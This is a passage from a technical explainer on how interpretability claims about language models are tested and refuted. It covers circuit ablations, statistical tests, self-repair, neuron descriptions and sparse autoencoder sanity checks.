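Wang and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit by ablating whole heads at specific positions, replacing their outputs with average values. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different settings. Ablating connections instead of heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 per cent at the specified positions. Using replacement values from other inputs gave lower scores than using averages, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every position also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong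 name above the right one.

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as connections at particular positions, so this test fits their claim best, and the median above 100 per cent is awkward for that claim. If the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, it presumably lacks connections that weaken that preference in the model.

Even with the original kind of ablation, the result depended on small details. It was higher when more sentences were used to compute the averages and when the subject's name came first in the sentence. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging, instead of dividing one average by the other, also raised it. Across individual sentences, the middle half of the results spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Such outliers can occur when the full model gives the two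 names almost equal logits. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit "recovers" 20,000 per cent.

This weakens the sufficiency claim that "these heads recover 87 per cent of the behaviour". The figure is an average for one circuit under one kind of ablation, so it doesn't show that the circuit matches the model on each sentence. It is still true that the circuit recovers 87 per cent on average when average values replace all other heads at the stated positions. The evidence that particular heads matter and have particular roles is also unaffected, since Miller and colleagues did not repeat those experiments. They do point to causal scrubbing, a 2022 method for testing roles more strictly. For example, if a component's only role is to detect whether a number is even, replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on another should not change the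 output. A change would refute the claim about its role.

The circuit that Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, uses to recall which sport an athlete plays behaves much like the invented model with heads P and Q. Ablating the whole model with average values gave an accuracy of about one third, the same as guessing among the three possible sports. When the replacement activations came from a prompt about another athlete, both the circuit and the fully ablated model scored zero, because the other athlete always played a different sport and the new activations pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

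Miller and colleagues also studied a case where the right circuit is known. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. In a model compiled from a program that computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, one connection carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so under zero ablation the connection belongs in the circuit. Substituting activations from another input preserves the information, because positions are the same in every input, so with this method the connection can be left out. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that substitute activations from other inputs, but scored them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues made the algorithms work on connections and scored them against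 the circuit that fits the ablation they use, and all three were perfect.

For language, the choice of ablation also determines which task the circuit has to perform. With zero ablation, the circuit must include the components that determine that a name should come next. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences supplies that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but a paper has to state which one its circuit performs.

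### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

A score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. In three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the data fail to reject that hypothesis.

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit scores higher than the full model with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent.
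- **Independence:** after the circuit has been ablated, the remaining network's score is statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing a given connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant one would, in over 90 per cent of comparisons. For the irrelevant connections, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

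Shi and colleagues applied these tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. Those four were the indirect-object circuit, a circuit for continuing a repeated sequence (induction), one for completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year (greater-than), and one for predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation (docstring). The indirect-object and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits are in much smaller transformers.

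| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which it beat the model) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reverse a sequence | holds by design | pass | pass |
| Tracr, share of x | holds by design | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | fail (24%) | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail | fail |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail | unclear |

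The docstring entry is unclear because the main text describes the circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. They are an easy case, though, because a compiled program has no other tasks and no training that might have left redundant parts. Among the discovered circuits, only the induction circuit came close to the ideal, and both circuits in GPT-2 small failed every test.

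Failing the equivalence test doesn't refute a claim that a circuit recovers most of the behaviour. The test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails. A pass can also be weak evidence, because a test on little data rarely rejects anything. The induction data came from 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real difference.

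The minimality result can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in their circuit made a difference, because the two tests differed. Wang and colleagues looked for a setting in which each head mattered, often by first removing other heads of its class, whereas Shi and colleagues removed one connection from an otherwise intact circuit. A redundant component can pass only the first test. When Shi and colleagues removed connections cumulatively, starting with the least important, the indirect-object circuit could lose about 20 per cent of them and the greater-than circuit about half without much loss of faithfulness.

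Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. In each, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is no better than a stated share of random circuits, and rejecting it means the circuit passes. The sufficiency test requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. The two circuits in GPT-2 small passed even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model's connections, and the other two passed when they contained 30 per cent. The partial necessity test requires that ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating at least 90 per cent of random circuits of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they were drawn from the whole model. The discovered circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though most fail the strict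 tests.

In tests of necessity on the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from altered inputs, but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to copy the name in their place, and the published circuit includes these as backup name movers. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss.

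Suppose head A adds 3 to the right answer's score. Head B adds nothing while A is active, but adds 3 when A is ablated. Ablating either head alone leaves the score unchanged, while ablating both lowers it by 3. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither was involved, although A produces the whole effect in every normal run. The unchanged score after ablating A alone refutes the claim that the model needs A to give the right answer, but it doesn't show whether A normally produces that answer.

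Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that layers also compensate for one another in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for single heads on a million tokens of ordinary text and found it across model sizes and families. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head will often show some effect but understate what the head does.

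Compensation doesn't always mean that a spare part takes over. *Copy Suppression* (2023), which also gives a later account of the circuit's negative heads, compares each later component's contribution before the name movers are ablated, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. Its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

The two negative name movers accounted for 39 per cent of the repair. If a head normally lowers the right answer's score by 2 and now lowers it by only 1, it has contributed 1 to the repair without copying a name.

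Researchers can prevent self-repair during a test. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) replace the activations of some heads while holding some later components at their original values, so that these can't respond. In the ordinary test, replacing the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and replacing the backups had an effect of 0.74, so the backups looked more important. When the later components could not compensate, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups' effect in the ordinary test also suggests that they contribute in the intact model, so their name is not quite accurate. If the name movers had shown no effect when later components could not compensate, that would have been much better evidence against their involvement than a small effect in the ordinary test.

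An ablation can also miss a component because it doesn't remove the relevant information. The compiled program that counts the letter x uses its positional connection on every input, yet replacing the activation with one from another input has no effect, because both activations contain the same positional information. Before a null result counts as a refutation, the researcher has to show that the ablation removed what the component was supposed to provide and that nothing downstream compensated for the loss.

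### Benchmarks and newer tests

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a public benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits and, in a separate track, features. It covers four tasks and five models. For circuits, two kinds of method did best: attribution, which estimates the importance of each component or connection, and mask optimisation, which learns which ones to keep. In a competition based on the benchmark, entrants submitted circuits of several sizes, and the organisers scored them by the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the best improvements came from combining several methods and from dropping components whose contribution was unstable.

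A circuit can get a larger area under the curve by exceeding the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), for example, reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that its logit difference is more than three times the full model's. Such a circuit would score well even though it has not reproduced the model's behaviour. The benchmark therefore has a second metric, the distance from a faithfulness of 1, which gets worse whether a circuit exceeds the model or falls short of it.

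Faithfulness scores can favour the worse of two circuits of the same size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made variants of published circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. They scored each variant's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, then checked how often its answers agreed with the model's on new prompts. For the indirect-object task, the more faithful circuit agreed with the model less often in 6.1 per cent of pairs when activations were replaced with those from other inputs, 24.7 per cent with averages and 19.5 per cent with zeros. For the greater-than task with zeros, the rate was 53.4 per cent, which is worse than chance. Among circuits found by four existing discovery methods, it was between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent with activations from other inputs.

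Geng and colleagues attribute these reversals partly to the ablation itself, because it gives the retained components inputs that never occur in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected cases. But Geng and colleagues measured their standard of comparison, agreement with the model's answers, while ablating with activations from other inputs, so the higher rates for averages and zeros partly reflect the disagreement between kinds of ablation that Miller and colleagues found. When both sides of the comparison used the same ablation, the wrong choices on the indirect-object task lowered agreement by only 2.75 percentage points on average. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) addresses the differences between ablations by reporting results for several kinds separately.

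Other recent tests ask whether the model needs the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a measure called kill,

$$\text{Kill}(C) = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus C)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

which is 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating every component under study. A high value may only mean that the circuit contains parts the model needs for everything, such as the first feed-forward network in GPT-2 small. They therefore subtract the average damage that the same removal does to other tasks.

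Random comparison sets can make a necessity test too easy to pass, because most connections in a model have little effect on any one task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, uses a harder test. It compares the 20 connections ranked most important with the most damaging of 100 other sets of 20, drawn from connections ranked 21 to 200. None of these sets was as damaging as the top 20 in any of the models. If even one had been more damaging, that would have refuted the claim that the method had found the 20 connections that matter most.

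## How is a claim about a feature tested, and what refutes it?

"This neuron represents days of the week" can express at least four claims, which researchers also make about features from sparse autoencoders. A neuron here is a single number in the hidden layer of one of the model's feed-forward networks, and it fires on a token when its activation is above zero.

| Claim | Test | Result that refutes it |
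|---|---|---|
| Days can be decoded from the activations. | Train a probe on some sentences and try it on others. | The probe does no better than guessing. |
| The neuron fires whenever the text mentions a day. | Present all seven days in varied sentences. | False negatives, such as silence on "Thursday". |
| The neuron fires only then. | Search a large body of text for anything that activates it. | False positives, such as firing on "March". |
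| The model uses the neuron to process days. | On a task that depends on the day, insert the neuron's value from a sentence about another day. | The answer does not change to fit the other day. |

The claim that a neuron fires on every day of the week and on nothing else can fail in two ways. A neuron that fires on every token catches all seven days but has many false positives, while one that fires only on "Wednesday" has no false positives but misses the other six days. A single error of either kind refutes the claim if it is read literally, so a useful claim states how many errors it allows. Even a neuron that makes neither kind of error may have no effect on what the model writes.

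Decodability is the easiest claim to support, because a model computes its activations from the text and they retain much of the text's information. A probe can also learn the task from its own training examples, so researchers run controls that scramble the variable's identity. A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, because a more flexible probe might succeed on the same activations, or the researcher may have picked the wrong variable, as happened in early work on models that play the board game Othello.

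Testing whether a model uses a feature requires an intervention. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* notes that many interventions change several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, or have the same effect as interventions on quite different features. An effect on several behaviours counts against the claim that the feature carries just one variable. Success on only some inputs refutes the claim for the others. If intervening on different features has the same effect, the researcher can't call any of them *the* feature for that behaviour. No effect refutes the claim that the model uses the feature on this task, provided the task depends on the variable and no other component compensates. A successful intervention can also mislead if the inserted value activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

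### Scoring a written description

Language models have too many neurons for people to describe by hand. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 received texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what activates the neuron. Then, using only the description, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a set of texts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

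This made a description into a prediction, but the prediction was easy to get right. The score came from ten texts, five that contained the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a bad description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five texts with strong activations all contain "2000", so only the random ones can reveal the mistake. If a share $p$ of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

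$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5 per cent, so the score would almost never show that the description is wrong about half of what it covers.

### Descriptions that can fail

Huang and colleagues treated each description as the claim that the neuron fires on every string that fits the description and on no others. They tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To find false negatives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To find false positives, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description.

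Huang and colleagues found that, on average, a neuron fired on 64 per cent of the test strings that fitted its description. Only 50 per cent of the test strings on which it fired fitted the description. They treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so they call the first figure precision and the second recall. The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero when they paired descriptions with neurons at random. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

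These results refute most of the descriptions as "all and only" claims. They are weaker evidence against Bills and colleagues' claim that a description scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the original scores and their own, but all the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, so we can infer little from this about the scale as a whole.

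Some descriptions are too vague to refute. If a neuron's description is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", it isn't clear whether firing on a question mark is an error. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". "Pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food, or just mozzarella. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test and suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

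They also tested groups of neurons with a probe. The probe's F1 score was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose descriptions resembled the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 neurons picked at random from a layer. Information about a concept is spread so widely that a probe can decode it from almost any handful of neurons, so successful decoding is weak evidence about any particular neuron.

To test whether a model uses the neurons said to represent a concept, Huang and colleagues chose tasks whose answers depend on that concept, such as number, tense or location. For example, if certain neurons carry the year, then inserting their values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001". They compared neurons picked by their descriptions, neurons picked at random, and neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words. Except for numbers, the neurons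 picked by description did about as well as the random ones. Those that tracked the words did far better, and in the first layer the best 20 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of the layer's effect. So the layer carries information that the model uses, but the descriptions do not reliably identify the neurons that carry it. Huang and colleagues found no task on which intervening on a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They point out that the intervention might still work on an untried task, so each failure lowers confidence that the neuron is used somewhere but does not refute the claim.

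### Doctor or male?

More than one description can fit all the available data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives a hypothetical example in which a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender, and the English sentence gives none. Suppose one neuron causes the masculine article "el", and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might stand for "doctor", which would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, or it might stand for "male".

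On the training data, both readings predict exactly the same activations. So do "doctor or male" and "doctor and male". New sentences can separate all four:

| Sentence | "Doctor" | "Male" | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost his stethoscope. | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| The doctor lost her stethoscope. | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| The nurse lost his stethoscope. | silent | fires | fires | silent |
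| The nurse lost her stethoscope. | silent | silent | silent | silent |

Only the two middle sentences distinguish between the four readings. The paper's own example of a further input, "The doctor is the man", would not do so, because it mentions both a doctor and a man. Switching the neuron on by hand would not do so either. All four readings predict that the article will become "el", since by assumption the neuron causes that article. Such an intervention can show that the model uses the neuron, but not what the neuron stands for.

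The same paper correctly says that a "male" neuron's role in choosing the article would not imply bias, but it wouldn't rule out bias either. If such a neuron fires on "The doctor lost a stethoscope", some earlier part of the model has supplied a gender that the sentence lacks. A researcher could compare the sentence with "The nurse lost a stethoscope". If the neuron fires only for the doctor, the model is probably inferring gender from profession, but if it fires for both, the model may default to masculine.

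### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Tests of when a feature fires can show whether a direction predicts a concept. The claim that the model has this feature is stronger, because it implies that the network learned the feature and that neither the text nor the method of analysis is enough to produce it. One way to test this is to apply the same method to an untrained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each:

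- the trained model
- a copy with random weights that matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- a similar copy that kept the original embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer
- the model as it was before training
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent vector

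A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. The same model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues also found a clear gap in single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues repeated the measurements with several random seeds only for the smallest model, so there is less evidence about the exact size of the gap in the largest model.

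A random network can do this well because it treats each word consistently. Suppose an activation vector is a combination $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is a list with few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the sparse list $z$, so an autoencoder can find it again. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random non-linear layers also keep sparse structure and may add to it.

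One feature from a fully randomised network had the description "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Its three strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It probably responds to the token "Stark", so testing it on words like "owner" and "ruler" would probably refute the description.

Some features of random networks do have accurate descriptions. One fires on the word "papers", and its description names that word, so the feature's direction does predict a word. For a trained network, a score that random networks also reach therefore can't show that training produced the feature or that the model computes with it. A learned feature could get the same score, so the score neither establishes nor refutes the claim that the model has the feature. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may still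 capture more in trained networks.

Their own data contain some evidence that they do. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in random models it was lower and did not grow in the same way. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. Karvonen and colleagues, using chess games as data, also found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

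### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline they fixed the decoder, which gives each feature its direction, at random values and trained only the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. In another they fixed the encoder's weights. In the third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Most of the experiments used a layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a dictionary of 73,728 features.

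The soft-frozen baseline nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. In one comparison, its descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for those of the ordinary autoencoders. In another, it accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the ordinary autoencoders accounted for 85 per cent. It did equally well or slightly better on a test of causal editing, in which changing the features should make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

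This baseline is less random than it sounds. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular. A direction can therefore keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any other direction that training favours. The two baselines with fully fixed parts are stricter and did clearly worse. They accounted for only about 60 per cent of the variance and scored around 0.6 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. Those two measures can therefore at least partly distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one.

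Probing with a single feature can't distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with a fixed random decoder. Researchers picked the feature that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how well it predicted the label. The accuracy was 0.70 with either autoencoder. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A feature chosen this way may also predict the concept on new reviews, but its accuracy is not evidence that the model uses its direction.

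Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder all accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all among the most frequent. The fourth, called TopK because it keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. So a good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true features, although the TopK results show that recovering them is sometimes possible.

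### Are dictionary features the model's own units?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a canonical set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define such a set as unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

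One test of completeness added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that supplied missing information improved the reconstruction, while one that only repeated what the smaller dictionary already had made it worse, because that information was then counted twice. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary mostly improved the reconstruction, which refutes the claim that the smaller dictionaries were complete. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the dictionary of 768 resembled it.

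Larger dictionaries can also merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them for a blue square, while a larger dictionary with nine, one for each combination, uses only one. Because training rewards using few features at a time, it favours a single "blue square" feature even if the network represents the colour and the shape separately.

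To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the components accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the directions are not simply sums of their components. Splitting a direction this way also doesn't show that the model uses the components in its computation.

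The Einstein feature may still predict mentions of Einstein very well. But the experiments suggest that finding it in a dictionary isn't enough to conclude that Einstein is one of the model's basic variables, because the list of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

### Features that change between training runs

The list also depends on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. For each of the 16,384 features in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared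 in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

An unstable feature need not be noise, because there can be several equally good ways to describe the same activations. If $u$ and $v$ are two directions, then

$$3u + v = 2(u + v) + (u - v).$$

One dictionary might contain $u$ and $v$, and another $u + v$ and $u - v$. Both reconstruct the same activation exactly with two active features, yet none of their features match. The two dictionaries do share the plane that contains all four directions.

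Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better on the plane than on the individual directions within it.

In GPT-2, the unstable features also lay in similar subspaces from run to run. But these subspaces effectively took up 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, so the finding is much less specific than a shared plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say it doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

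An unstable feature, one that doesn't reappear in another run, may still predict its concept accurately in the run that produced it. But if another run describes the same activations without the feature, that counts against the claim that the model has this particular feature. A claim about the whole subspace can hold even if the claim about the individual direction fails.

Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which description scores may not do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, while the descriptions could still score highly. This partly answers the problem Heap and colleagues raised, but stability is not sufficient either, because a method that returned the same arbitrary dictionary every time would be perfectly stable. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable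 features in these experiments, but it reconstructed the activations less well.

The unstable features also had less effect on the model. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them from the reconstruction barely changed the model's predictions of the next token, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to offset their lower frequency. But this result is an average over ordinary text, and a feature that matters only on rare inputs would barely affect that average. To refute the claim that the model uses a rare feature, a researcher would have to remove it on the inputs that activate it.

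## What can a model's behaviour show about its mechanism?

A single counterexample can refute a claim about behaviour if it falls within the range the claim states. For example, the claim that GPT-2 small always prefers the right name on sentences like the one about Mary and John is false, because Wang and colleagues found exceptions in 0.7 per cent of their sentences. Those exceptions do not refute the claim that it does so in at least 99 per cent of such sentences. Refuting that claim would take a sample with a rate clearly below 99 per cent. A failure on sentences with three names refutes neither claim, because neither covers them.

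Claims that use psychological words are harder to test. The claim that a chat model "knows why it answered B" may only mean that the model, when asked for its reason, names whatever changed its answer, which transcripts can refute. But most people who say it also mean that the computation behind the explanation draws on whatever produced the answer. Transcripts can't refute this, because the computation might draw on the cause even if the explanation doesn't mention it. They can't confirm it either, because a model with a hint in its prompt could name the hint by guessing that it mattered, as an onlooker would.

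A model's behaviour can rule out some mechanisms, but it can't distinguish between mechanisms that would produce the same outputs on every input tested.

### Two networks with identical outputs

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example using two networks, each with four on/off units that update simultaneously. In the recurrent network, each unit switches on if an odd number of the other three are on, with occasional errors. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is its state two updates later. Over those two updates, the starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 each enter the calculation twice and cancel out, while that of unit 1 enters three times and remains, so the output is a noisy copy of the input.

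The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. Its output, unit 3 after two updates, is also a noisy copy of the input. With the error rates that He and colleagues chose, the output matches the input about 58 per cent of the time in both networks.

The networks differ in integrated information, written φ, which is roughly the causal power a system would lose if its parts were disconnected. φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain, where influence runs only one way. Integrated information theory identifies φ with consciousness, though researchers dispute whether the theory is scientific. φ is useful to He and colleagues because it depends on a network's mechanism and not on its output.

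Setting the input and reading the output at this delay cannot show which network is which, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four interior units gives the same odds after about four trials. He and colleagues also prove that for every recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a feed-forward network with the same outputs at that delay. But each equivalence they constructed holds only for a particular delay or recording, and a different measurement distinguishes the networks.

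Recording only part of a network's internal activity can be as uninformative as observing only its behaviour. If one unit of a four-unit network goes unrecorded, networks whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical data. The largest possible φ for a network of this size is 1.21 bits.

### How many trials a claim needs

He and colleagues write a claim about a mechanism $\theta$ as $F(\theta) > c$, where $F$ is some quantity that depends on the mechanism, such as φ. A certificate is a rule for when to stop the experiment and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the rule may assert it with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the true mechanism. What such a rule can achieve depends on the information distance

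$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

Here $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms for which the claim is false, $a$ ranges over the kinds of trial available, and $w_a$ is the share of trials of kind $a$. The KL term is the average evidence, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, that one trial of kind $a$ provides for the true mechanism over $\theta'$. The researcher chooses the mix of trials that gives the most evidence per trial against the rival hardest to distinguish from the true mechanism, and $D^*$ is that amount of evidence.

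A certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials of this experiment can establish the claim. This happens, for example, when the equivalence class contains some mechanisms for which the claim is true and others for which it is false.

For a numerical example, suppose the claim is that an interchange intervention on certain attention heads changes the answer as predicted in more than 90 per cent of cases. The true rate is 95 per cent, and the closest rival has a rate of exactly 90. The average evidence per trial is

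$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.0167.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is about 3.0, so testing the claim takes at least 3.0/0.0167 trials on average, or about 180. If the true rate is only 91 per cent, the evidence per trial falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200.

A claim can hold by a wide margin and still take many trials to establish. Some quantities, including φ, jump when the mechanism changes slightly. Near one such jump, φ was always about 0.39 bits above the claimed threshold of 0.5 bits, but halving the distance to the jump quadrupled the minimum number of trials needed to establish the claim.

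These results assume that the list of rivals includes every mechanism that might be the true one, and that the interventions work as described. The language-model audits also assume that each trial uses a prompt pair drawn independently from the same population. Certificates reach the lower bound on trials only as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and at an $\alpha$ of 5 per cent the circuit claims took 3.5 to 19 times as many trials as the bound. The work is a recent preprint, and He and colleagues ran each live audit only once.

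### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Perfect accuracy on a task doesn't determine the size of a model's circuit. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the binary digits read so far contain an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units in each network on which an interchange intervention succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

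For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the study by He and colleagues counted only the heads whose exchange at the last token is enough to switch the answer while the rest of the model stays intact. GPT-2 small needed three such heads, and five models with the same architecture but different random seeds needed two each. This doesn't contradict the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues published for the same task, because that circuit also includes earlier heads that supply these with information.

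He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, a search proposed sets of heads, and a pilot estimated how often interventions on them succeed. Before running the certificates on fresh prompts, they registered claims of the form "at most $k$ heads suffice" and predicted how many interventions each would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the registered 80 per cent interval for 89 per cent of them.

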